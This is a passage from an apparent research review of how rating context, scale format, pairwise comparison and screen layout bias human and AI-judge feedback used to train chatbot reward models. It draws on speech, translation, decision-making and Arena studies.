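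The problem doesn't depend on the particular formula either. The researchers prove that if a rater's scores depend only on an item's position and its rank so far, and a higher rank always gets a higher score, then with four or more items some order will always produce a reversal. Range-frequency theory rules out such reversals within a batch only if the annotator already knows the whole batch.

In a further experiment, one group saw the five smallest of ten circles followed by the five largest, and another group saw the five largest twice. The average scores for the same final five circles were 8.99 and 6.78 out of 10. The averages should have differed, because the instructions were to rate each circle relative to the whole set. The right averages were 8 for the group that saw all ten sizes and 5.5 for the group that saw only large ones. The workers who started with small circles raised their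 scores too far, and the others had not lowered theirs enough. Annotators who have a written definition of each score have less need to work out the scale from the items, so their scores may shift less.

Something similar may happen with whole texts. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator's impression afterwards was that a run of subjective texts might have led them to look for signs of objectivity and rate the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. When two of the annotators rescored 250 texts four months later, each agreed more closely with the other (a correlation of 0.678) than with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). Going through the same batch together might have aligned their scales. But the team had picked most of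 those texts because the original scores clashed, which alone would lower the correlations with the first round.

### When the whole batch improves

The largest shifts in real annotation data come from replacing the batch. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a listening test in which 304 people rated clips from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesizers and a few natural recordings, on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). They then ran four tests with new listeners, using only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of those sources. The sources' scores changed, which would not have happened if ratings were absolute.

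The largest drop in each new test was between 0.89 and 1.28 points. The drop of 1.28 came in the test with only 11 sources, for the source that now ranked last. No clip from those 11 sources was rated "very bad" in the original test, but many received that rating when listeners heard nothing worse. Chance can't easily explain a drop of this size, since each source had 304 ratings in the original test. A generally harsher group of listeners wouldn't explain it either, because a few of the best sources scored up to 0.15 points higher than before.

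The listeners only partly stretched the rating scale to fit the clips they heard. Even when every clip was good, they chose high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. Range-frequency theory would predict roughly this for people who also judge by standards they formed earlier.

The order of the 11 sources changed a good deal. Its rank correlation with the original order was 0.83 in the test with 93 sources but only 0.31 in the narrow test with 11. In the original test, however, only two of the 55 pairs of these sources differed significantly, and both pairs kept their order. In the narrow test, 25 pairs differed significantly. Removing the weak sources thus made the ratings harsher but also more informative about small differences.

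Comparison-set effects could mislead anyone who compares ratings across years. The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these tests used different listeners, sentences and settings, but suspect that stronger competing systems explain some of the decline. In a more closely matched case they cite, three older systems lost a full point when listeners heard them together with four modern ones. The older systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. If a developer collects ratings in rounds, each with a better chatbot, and pools the raw scores, the reward model could learn to treat a mediocre answer from the first round as equal to a good one from the third.

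Machine translation has long had a version of this problem, because evaluation campaigns compare many systems and no annotator can see them all at once. If annotators see one system mostly beside the best systems, it wins fewer comparisons, whether or not anyone's judgment has changed. Campaigns that collect ratings try to correct for strict and lenient annotators by standardizing scores, which means subtracting the mean score of a batch or an annotator and dividing by the standard deviation. Knowles and Lo describe how the annual WMT campaign did this, and how, from 2019, batches made of whole documents no longer aimed to cover every system. Standardizing scores from such batches can add an error. If an annotator gives a translation 80 in a batch with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, the standardized score is +1. In a batch with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 10, the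 same 80 becomes −0.5, even though the annotator's opinion of the translation is the same.

The most relevant recent evidence is *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), in which professional translators rated Japanese translations of English documents. Nine of the ten versions came from machine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4, and one came from a human professional. The annotators saw one to four translations at a time, marked the errors, and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The same translation appeared beside different neighbors, and stronger neighbors lowered its score by about 0.5 points on average. The effect ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points depending on the measure, always in the same direction. When translations were shown one at a time, the systems' average scores ran from 58.0 to 80.4, so the effect is far too small to matter for most comparisons.

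This effect is much smaller than the speech result because the translators had a detailed description of what each band of scores meant and could go back and change earlier scores. More importantly, each annotator eventually saw every version of a document, spread over several screens. The researchers varied which versions shared a screen and kept the larger batch the same, whereas the speech experiment varied the batch. The half-point shift is therefore an estimate of how a strong translation on the same screen affects annotators who already know the full range of quality. It provides little evidence about annotators who only ever see good translations.

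All ten versions also scored higher when they shared the screen with one other translation than when they appeared alone, by 5.0 to 10.7 points. The weakest system gained the most, and the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 22.4 points to 17.5. With two translations on the screen, annotators spent less time on each and marked fewer errors (1.3 per passage instead of 1.9), so they may have missed some. Each annotator saw a given document in only one layout, so differences between documents or annotators may also have contributed. Still, a developer who pools ratings from single-answer and two-answer screens could introduce a much bigger shift than any caused by the quality of the neighboring answer.

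Translation ratings moved towards the previous item's score in the 2013 data, while speech ratings fell when the other samples in the test were better. These results are compatible because the studies measured different effects. Mathur's team standardized each worker's scores, which removes any shift that affects a worker's whole batch equally, so their regression could detect only the effect of the previous item. Cooper and Yamagishi compared whole tests and did not measure that effect. An annotator could easily show both effects, rating everything in a strong batch lower while also scoring each item a little too close to the last one.

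### Examples, calibration items and reference answers

Developers can also choose part of the comparison set deliberately, by showing annotators examples before they start. The clearest evidence that such examples matter comes from web search, where annotators judge whether documents are relevant to a query. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes work by Scholer and colleagues (2013), which found that annotators who first saw documents of low relevance rated later documents more highly than those who first saw moderately or highly relevant ones. The early documents seem to have set a threshold for the rest. If guideline examples act in the same way, annotators whose guidelines show mostly bad answers will score more generously than those whose guidelines show mostly excellent ones.

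Even incidental examples may shift scores. In the circle experiment, workers gave larger circles higher scores when rating their first circle, before they had any earlier ones to compare it with. Wang and Pananjady think the shapes in the instructions may have served as anchors, though workers may also have judged the circles against the size of their screens.

Descriptions of each score can also give annotators a standard. In a smaller campaign, Zouhar and colleagues compared an older set of guidelines, which explained four points on the scale in a few words each, with a new set that described five bands of scores in detail. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The team also added a longer tutorial and a color-coded scale with fixed steps, so the descriptions may not account for the whole drop. Better agreement also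 does not prove that the scores are more accurate. A standard that makes every annotator two points too strict causes no disagreement, just as a shared order caused none among the 15 translation workers.

Audio researchers put anchors into the test itself. In a format called MUSHRA, listeners rate several versions of a recording together with a hidden copy of the original and one or more deliberately degraded copies, which are meant to set the low end of the scale. But Cooper and Yamagishi report an earlier experiment in which scores changed depending on whether most of the other samples were good or bad, even though the anchors stayed the same.

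Listeners can also misjudge the anchors. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) compared three groups, totaling 42 listeners, and found that one group rated the middle anchor almost as low as the worst one. Its listeners were well trained in spotting flaws in sound but typically had no experience with this kind of test. The researchers suspect that the official training procedure and its terminology contributed, and they question whether anchors need that label. A listener who knows that something is an "anchor" may conclude that it is supposed to sound bad. The study also included a second inexperienced group, so inexperience alone may not be the cause.

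Calibration items have a different purpose. Many annotators score the same ones, which lets a developer see who is strict and who is lenient. In the 2022 WMT campaign, Knowles and Lo found that annotators used the 0–100 scale in very different ways even when scoring the same translations. Part of the variation comes from what people expect. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation*, note that evaluators' expectations of translation quality differ between language pairs, and report that their calibration method made assessments across up to 14 pairs more consistent. Wang and Pananjady cite the essay section of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, as a favorable case. Full-time graders see so many essays that they develop a steady sense of the range, and occasional calibration essays with feedback keep them on track. It helps that the range of essays hardly changes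 from month to month, whereas the range of chatbot answers changes with every new model.

A reference answer beside the item sets the strongest standard, because the annotator looks at it during every judgment. The workers in the 2013 translation data saw a human translation and rated how much of its meaning the machine version captured. This lets people who can't read the source language do the task, and it probably makes their scores more consistent. But because they are comparing against one particular good translation, they may mark down a correct one that makes different choices. The risk is greater for chatbot answers, since two excellent replies to a request for advice may have almost nothing in common. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to prefer answers that resemble the references.

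### What carries over to chatbot feedback

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly varied the earlier items or example answers shown to people giving feedback on chatbot answers. The most closely related papers call for such an experiment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists order effects and shifting reference points among the likely distortions, and proposes randomizing the order to estimate them. Its analysis of PRISM found that identical content had received ratings across the entire scale, but different standards, changing moods and carelessness could all produce that variation even if other answers had no influence. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats the annotator's attention and mood during labeling as a plausible and testable source of distortion, but doesn't measure the effect either.

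The existing results therefore have to stand in. Expressed as a share of the width of the rating scale, they look like this:

| Source | What people rated | What changed | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zouhar and colleagues | Recent, mostly AI translations | Stronger neighbors on the screen | 0.5% on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Films | A loved or a hated film just before | 2% on average |
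| Wang and Pananjady | Circle sizes | The first half of the batch | 25% on average |
| Cooper and Yamagishi | Mostly synthetic speech | The whole batch | 32% for the most affected source |

A careful annotator with good guidelines is probably most like the professional translators, so any one neighboring answer is likely to have little effect on that annotator's scores. The larger numbers are a better guide to what could happen when the whole supply of answers changes, such as when a developer retires an old model and annotators stop seeing its mistakes. How much larger the effect would be is uncertain, because circle size is a single visible quantity with no correct score outside the set, so context can easily shift its ratings, and the speech figure is the largest drop of any source, not an average.

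Chatbot answers differ from all these items in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Consecutive answers often concern unrelated prompts, and a recipe is hard to compare with a piece of code, which should weaken the influence of earlier items. But "helpful" is vaguer than fidelity to a source text, so annotators may rely more on comparisons with whatever they have just read.

Replacing the annotators with AI judges might not avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues gave language models either four irrelevant or four perfectly relevant documents for a query, followed by four fairly relevant ones. On most queries, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models scored the fairly relevant documents lower when they followed perfectly relevant ones, as the human assessors had. With eight documents in each part, the larger Llama 2 model tended to score them higher instead. All of these models are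 now old. *AMEL* (2026) had three small models judge 21 items within one conversation and reports a dramatic drift from "yes" to "no" when the items ran from clearly positive to clearly negative. This is weak evidence that earlier items affected the judgments, because a perfect judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. The models showed no drift when positive and negative items alternated.

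Reward models are trained mostly on pairwise choices, where an annotator becoming stricter or more lenient overall should rarely change the winner. The results above are therefore most worrying for judgments of an answer against a standard, such as ratings, labels for harmful content and Arena's "both bad" votes.

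## Do rating scales and pairwise choices put the same answer ahead?

Ratings and pairwise choices differ in what the annotator can see. Someone rating one answer compares it with a remembered standard, while someone choosing between two can compare them directly and may notice strengths and gaps that are hard to see in one answer alone. So a developer can't safely turn ratings into choices by checking which answer scored higher, as they could if annotators' strictness were the only difference between the formats.

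### Judging one at a time and side by side

In a classic demonstration, Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, while students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the intact one. Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easy to judge, so it counts for more.

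In another experiment, students said how much they would pay job candidates. One candidate had written 70 programs in a fictional computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both would have paid the more experienced candidate $33,200 and the other $31,200. Of the students who saw only one, those who saw the more experienced candidate would have paid $26,800, and those who saw the other would have paid $32,700. They also said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant.

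Something similar could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose an annotator values answer A's clearer layout at two points and answer B's fuller coverage of the question at three. Side by side, B wins by a point. An annotator who sees only A can tell that the layout is clear but may not realize what the answer leaves out. If an annotator rating the answers separately notices only half of the difference in coverage, that difference is worth 1.5 points, and A is rated half a point higher.

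*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes the evaluation mode (whether options are judged together or separately) from the response scale (a choice, a price or a rating). The students who evaluated the dictionaries and the candidates always answered in dollars, so only the mode can explain the reversals. In an older experiment that the paper reviews, both the mode and the scale changed. When people chose between two ways of settling a dispute, 75% preferred a settlement that gave them $600 and a neighbor $800 to one that gave each $500. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Replacing ratings with pairwise choices usually changes both the mode and the scale too, but the mode may matter more. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people who evaluated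 gambles separately preferred the high-variance ones whether they were choosing gambles or pricing them.

Many ratings used as AI feedback, including those in HelpSteer2 and PRISM, were given on screens that showed more than one answer, so they may resemble pairwise choices more than ratings of answers seen alone. Even an annotator who sees one answer at a time may remember the previous one, so Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum.

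Seeing both options sometimes leads to a clearly better judgment. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. But *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* argues that side-by-side evaluation is not reliable either, because it can give too much weight to differences that hardly affect anyone's experience. A chatbot user normally reads only one answer, so a slightly livelier opening might decide a comparison between two answers but make no difference to that user.

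### How often the formats disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first large comparison of ratings and pairwise choices on language-model answers. It used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen people rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 saw pairs and chose the better answer or "equal". Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, counting equal ratings as a tie. These matched the direct choices on 40.6% of the pairs.

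| Verdict from ratings | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 ahead | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 ahead | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that about 60% of the feedback can yield contradictory preferences, but most of those contradictions are pairs that tied in one format and had a winner in the other (45.0% of all pairs). The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winner was the same in 66% of those.

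That is still low. If the verdicts from the two formats had been unrelated, with each verdict as common as it was in the data, the formats would have matched on 33% of all pairs and on half of those where both named a winner. People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's pairwise choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half credit when only one side said "equal". With the same half credit, agreement between ratings and choices is 63.1%, compared with 40.6% without it.

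The two formats agreed about as well as one person agrees with three others doing the same task. If the formats measured the same thing, they should have agreed somewhat better, because combining three people's judgments on each side removes some noise. The shortfall could come from the format, the coarse rating scale or the different groups of annotators.

Noise alone could explain why the two formats agree only 66% of the time. If one answer in each pair is truly better and each format picks it 78% of the time, with independent errors, the formats would agree in $0.78^2 + 0.22^2 = 0.66$ of cases. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 pairwise judgments after three days, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which is only slightly more consistent. That study used different answers and single judgments, so it is only a rough benchmark, but it doesn't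 suggest that changing the format adds much disagreement.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of showing the answers together. They collected another set of 1–7 ratings with both answers in view and compared the resulting order with the one from separate ratings. The two orders disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, although the scale was the same. This fits the idea that seeing a competing answer changes what people attend to. But without a second set of separate ratings to compare with the first, it is impossible to tell how much of the 58% is ordinary disagreement, including ties.

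If the formats favored different qualities, the reversals should follow a pattern, but there is little evidence of one. The answers in inconsistent pairs were closer in quality than those in consistent pairs, but noise would also produce that result. Length doesn't explain the reversals either, since the preferred and rejected answers in the human choices both averaged 49.5 words. A few annotators explained their judgments, but the accounts conflict. According to the paper's abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when choosing. In the main text's example, however, the people choosing preferred an answer because it was dense, and the people rating marked it down for the same reason.

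*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats using the same people. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs, with ties allowed. The experts' rankings were more similar when built from choices than from ratings, scoring 0.795 and 0.697 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rankings from choices were also better at separating paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low tiers, with a success rate of 92%, compared with 86% for rankings from ratings.

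Pairwise choices had an advantage because each expert compared a painting with about 24 others on each quality but rated it only once. Zhao and colleagues report that choices still did better with the number of judgments equalized. But some of the extra agreement could be shared error, if a vivid difference between two paintings distracts every expert in the same way.

The choices also couldn't show whether a painting was good or only better than the others. To put the paintings on the 1–5 scale, the team used those whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. With the fixed points, two methods of converting choices into scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. Scores from reward models trained only on choices also can't show whether an answer is good or only better than the others, because the data don't determine a zero point for each prompt.

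### Are AI judges' scores harder to fool?

The clearest evidence that a feature of an answer can help it more in one format than in the other comes from AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from six older models. A judge compared two answers, and another model then rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting model was told to change only the tone and to leave even factual mistakes in place. The judge then compared the answers again. On average across four judges, the rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of pairwise choices but only about 9% of comparisons based on separate scores from 1 to 7. All three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

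In another experiment, both answers followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions, and one of them had been rewritten in the same way. The judges had to assess how well each answer followed the instructions, so the right verdict was a tie. On rating scales, they gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases, depending on the judge. In pairwise choices, they declared a tie in only 2–7%, even though the judging prompt offered that option.

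Coarse scores would flip less often than pairwise choices even if style influenced the judge just as much, so these results don't necessarily show that scoring makes a judge harder to fool. Suppose a judge's impression of two answers is 4.8 and 5.1, and an assertive rewrite raises the weaker one to 5.3. The rewrite changes the winner of a pairwise choice, but on a whole-number scale both answers get a 5 before and after. When whole-number scores do differ, the lower-scored answer trails by at least one point and has to gain at least two to overtake the other. Tripathi and colleagues describe weighting each possible score by its probability, which would normally give fractions. The large number of exact ties suggests that the scores were rounded at some point or that the judges put nearly all the probability on one number.

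A better test is whether the judge can still spot a worse answer. The team wrote answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions and compared each with an answer that broke none. When the tone was left unchanged, the judge usually picked out the better answer in both formats, especially when the worse one broke several instructions. When the worse answers were made more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for those that broke one or two instructions, but scoring accuracy barely changed. Ties can't explain this result, because accuracy counted only the cases where the judge put the better answer ahead.

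The advantage may not extend to other kinds of quality. Anyone can check whether an answer has three paragraphs without seeing another answer, so Hsee's theory predicts that separate scores will work well for such instructions. A relevant side effect missing from a medical explanation is much harder to notice, and a rival answer that mentions it would help. Tripathi's team tested only instruction-following on the deliberately worse answers, and used open models from 2024 as judges. The rewriting may also have improved some of the MT-Bench answers in ways unrelated to tone.

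Style can affect human ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had annotators rate the quality of answers from 1 to 5 and had other people rate how assertive each answer was. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68. Part of this could arise because good answers also tend to sound confident. But when answers were assertive, annotators looking for factual errors missed more of the errors that the researchers found in a careful check. The annotators saw two answers per screen, so the study doesn't show whether ratings of single answers would have been less affected.

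AI judges often contradict themselves when the format changes, particularly when the answers are close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models score answers separately and compare them in pairs. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the answer with the higher score also won the comparison 46–78% of the time, depending on the judge. When all the answers came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 20–42%. This second case resembles reinforcement learning, where a reward model ranks several answers from one chatbot. Two sets of random verdicts with no ties would agree about half the time, so the low rates probably reflect many equal scores, as in the human data.

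Feng and colleagues suspect that judges also change their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had a judge write down its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, it reversed its verdict less often when they swapped the order of the answers. The problem extends beyond chatbot answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), language models answered questions about single items and about pairs of offers, and their replies didn't fit one consistent set of dollar values. The paper proposes putting the same questions to people next, since people's stated valuations also depend on how a question is framed.

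### Scale points, ties and degrees of preference

Rating scales with fewer points produce more ties. Suppose an annotator's impressions of two answers differ by 0.4 of a point on a 1–7 scale. If the impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, rounding gives both answers the same rating 60% of the time. On a 100-point slider, the same difference is about seven steps, so there would be no tie. Averaging ratings and then rounding, as Bansal and colleagues did when they measured agreement between annotators, also creates ties, because averages such as 4.7 and 5.3 both become 5.

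A finer scale isn't always more informative. People don't place a slider precisely, so a gap of two steps may mean nothing. If a developer turns slider ratings into preference pairs, the answer rated two steps higher is recorded as preferred, even if the annotator would have called the answers equal. Sliders also have a starting position, which could act as an anchor. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects ratings of chatbot answers, so a developer who uses sliders would need to test it, for example by randomizing the starting position.

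Offering a tie option can change what a reward model learns, depending on how training handles the ties. In the human data from Bansal and colleagues, 30.9% of the choices were ties, and the standard pairwise loss has no term for them. The team dropped tied pairs before training its reward model on choices, as developers often do. Suppose 100 people judge a pair, 40 choose A, 20 choose B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins at odds of 2 to 1, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the odds are 60 to 40 and the gap is 0.41. Forcing people to choose would also give 0.41 if the undecided split evenly. But a small difference in style could tip many of them the same way, and the fitted gap would then mostly reflect style.

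Training a reward model on ratings by regression preserves ties in the ratings. When two answers both receive a 5, training moves the model towards giving them equal scores, which is useful if they are equally good. If the scale is too coarse to register a difference between them, the model learns to ignore that difference.

Degrees of preference help separate firm judgments from near-ties. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called an answer "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The team therefore tested its models only on the "much better" pairs. With just 75 repeated judgments, the 15-point difference could easily be chance, but it is in the expected direction. A dataset that records only a winner gives both kinds of judgment equal weight. But dropping the weak preferences removes the close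 comparisons that a reward model needs when a chatbot's answers are all similar.

### Screen layout and the models trained on the labels

The arrangement of the screens can change the labels even when the questions and response options stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One version asked about both categories on one screen. Two used a separate screen for each category, in opposite orders. In the last two, people labeled all their tweets for one category and then went through them again for the other. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets.

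The share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 51.6% with the single screen to 59.0% when people labeled all their tweets for offensive language first. For hate speech, the range was 26.8% to 33.5%, again lowest with the single screen. In the versions with two passes, people applied each label less often when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have made the second pass less accurate. The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and they suspect it is the most common design.

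They then trained a separate language model on the labels from each version and tested all five on the combined labels from every version. For offensive language, accuracy (averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged from 77.2% for the model trained on single-screen labels to 80.2% for the best of the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. The single-screen model's predictions about offensive language also agreed less with those of the other four models (0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than those four agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). Since the tweets were the same and the researchers averaged accuracy over ten training runs, the way they collected the labels is the likely cause of these differences.

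These models classified tweets. Bansal and colleagues tested reward models, one trained on ratings and one on choices. Their human dataset was too small for training, so all the labels came from GPT-3.5. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected answers with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

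When people made pairwise choices, randomly selected Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time. Answers selected by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the model trained on choices won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the improvement over random selection was 5 points for the model trained on ratings and about 4.3 for the one trained on choices. Each format thus favored the reward model trained on the same kind of data. Bansal and colleagues call this evaluation inconsistency.

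The evidence is stronger for the pairwise result than for the ratings result. The choice-trained model leads by 5.9 points under pairwise choices, roughly two standard errors with 553 prompts. It trails by less than a point under ratings, or about four prompts. A more cautious reading is that training on choices helped when people made choices, and that ratings showed no clear difference between the two models. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, but GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so its own preferences would favor a match between training and evaluation.

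Kern and colleagues, however, found that models did no better on labels from the version they had been trained on than on labels from the other versions. Some versions produced labels that were easier for every model to predict. If that also holds for reward models, a high score on held-out data from the same screens is a poor reason to prefer one way of collecting feedback, since the screens may only have made the judgments more predictable.

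## Does the other answer on the screen change which answer wins?

A rater's strict or lenient mood should rarely change which answer wins a pairwise choice, but the competing answers might. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds between two answers depend only on their own scores, regardless of how similar they are or which other answers are available. Economists and psychologists have known of exceptions to this rule since the 1960s. One of these exceptions has now been found in votes on chatbots, but it is less clear whether it affects reward models.

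### Three effects of an extra option

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and half of the annotators prefer a funny one while half prefer a sentimental one. If a second funny toast about as good as the first is added, each toast would get a third of the choices under Luce's axiom. More plausibly, the sentimental toast keeps its half and the two funny ones split the rest, so the odds of the sentimental toast over the first funny one rise from even to 2 to 1. This is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes its share of choices mainly from the options it resembles.

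Gerard Debreu raised the problem in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers retold it with a red bus and a blue bus. To explain it, Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that people choose by elimination. They pick a feature they want, drop every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left. Someone who wants a funny toast drops the sentimental one before comparing the two funny ones.

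The attraction effect involves a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the other options but not all of them. Suppose a user asks about mortgages and gets a short answer A and a longer, more thorough answer B. Now add answer C, which covers the same points as B in twice as many words. B dominates C because it is equally thorough and shorter, while A does not because it is less thorough than C. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, predicted that such a decoy would draw choices towards the option that dominates it, here B.

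In one study, 153 business students chose among cars, beers, restaurants and other products, each described by two attributes. One car got 44% of the choices without a decoy and 66% with one. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. They chose the favored options 53% of the time without the decoys and 56% with them, possibly because many repeated their earlier choices.

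This result violates regularity, a weaker rule than Luce's axiom. Under regularity, adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one that was already there. One explanation that Huber and colleagues consider, which resembles range-frequency theory, is that the wordy answer C stretches the range of lengths, so B no longer seems so long. Another explanation is that people compare the options two at a time and count wins, in which case B gets an easy extra win over C.

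The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, can arise when C is longer than B but also more thorough. B then no longer dominates C, but it is the middle option, and people tend to move towards the middle.

An equally good near-copy of an answer should take votes from the original (the similarity effect), while a slightly worse one should increase the original's votes (the attraction effect). A chatbot that answers the same prompt several times will produce both kinds of near-copy.

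### Does attraction depend on numbers?

In the 1982 experiment, as in most later ones, the products were described almost entirely by numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms or chose between films. The decoy never reliably raised the share of the option it resembled, and it lowered that share about as often as it raised it. Adding half-strength grape Kool-Aid cut the share of normal grape Kool-Aid from 53% to 39%. In the one study with a clearly significant change, adding a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water cut the share of the other spring water from 70% to 52%.

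Frederick and colleagues then changed only how the options were displayed. In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When a shaded wheel showed the same chances, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

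*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect, of which only 11 gave a reliable effect. Verbal descriptions and pictures made the effect smaller. Huber and colleagues replied that year. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites their reply for the view that the effect is reproducible when experiments keep the main features of the original design. That may well be true, but chatbot answers don't have those features, since raters don't see numeric scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity above each answer.

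Part of the dispute may come from which share researchers measure. Cai and Pleskac, in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations. All three effects robustly changed an option's share relative to its rival, but attraction and compromise only weakly changed its share of all choices. If two options have 50% each and a decoy takes 8 points from one of them, the other still has 50%, but its odds against its rival rise from 1.00 to 1.19. This satisfies regularity, because neither option's share of all choices rose, but violates Luce's axiom, because the odds between them changed. A reward model learns from those odds, so the relative share matters more for reward modeling.

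The effects can also reverse depending on how the options are laid out. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reviews experiments that presented the same table in two ways. When each option had its own row, people showed attraction and compromise effects but a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, they showed a similarity effect, little or no attraction effect and a reversed compromise effect. Attraction and compromise effects also grow with longer deliberation, while the similarity effect appears even when people have a quarter of a second to choose.

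One possible explanation, from *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023), is that people spend more time comparing the options that are more alike. All three effects appear in the paper's simulations under that assumption, so a layout that directs attention away from those comparisons could remove them.

Experience doesn't necessarily remove the effects either. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood let online workers choose between counting jobs and then do the ones they chose. The workers learned what they liked, but the extra options still influenced their choices, in the opposite direction to the standard attraction and compromise effects.

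Similarity is therefore the most likely of the three for chatbot answers. Its direction is uncertain, because annotators who read both answers in full may behave like people looking at one table, while annotators who compare them point by point may behave like people looking at the other.

### Near-copies on Arena

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so researchers can't use its votes to test how a third answer would affect the choice, though they can test whether the odds depend on how similar the two answers are. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Following Debreu, they expected voters to compare nearly identical answers on the few details that differ, so that the better one wins more consistently than the models' overall scores imply.

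The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes between them that had a winner. Based on their results against the same other models, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 60.3%. In log-odds, the gap between the two versions was 0.61 in the direct votes, about 1.45 times the predicted gap of 0.42.

To measure this for all related models, the researchers added a multiplier to the model:

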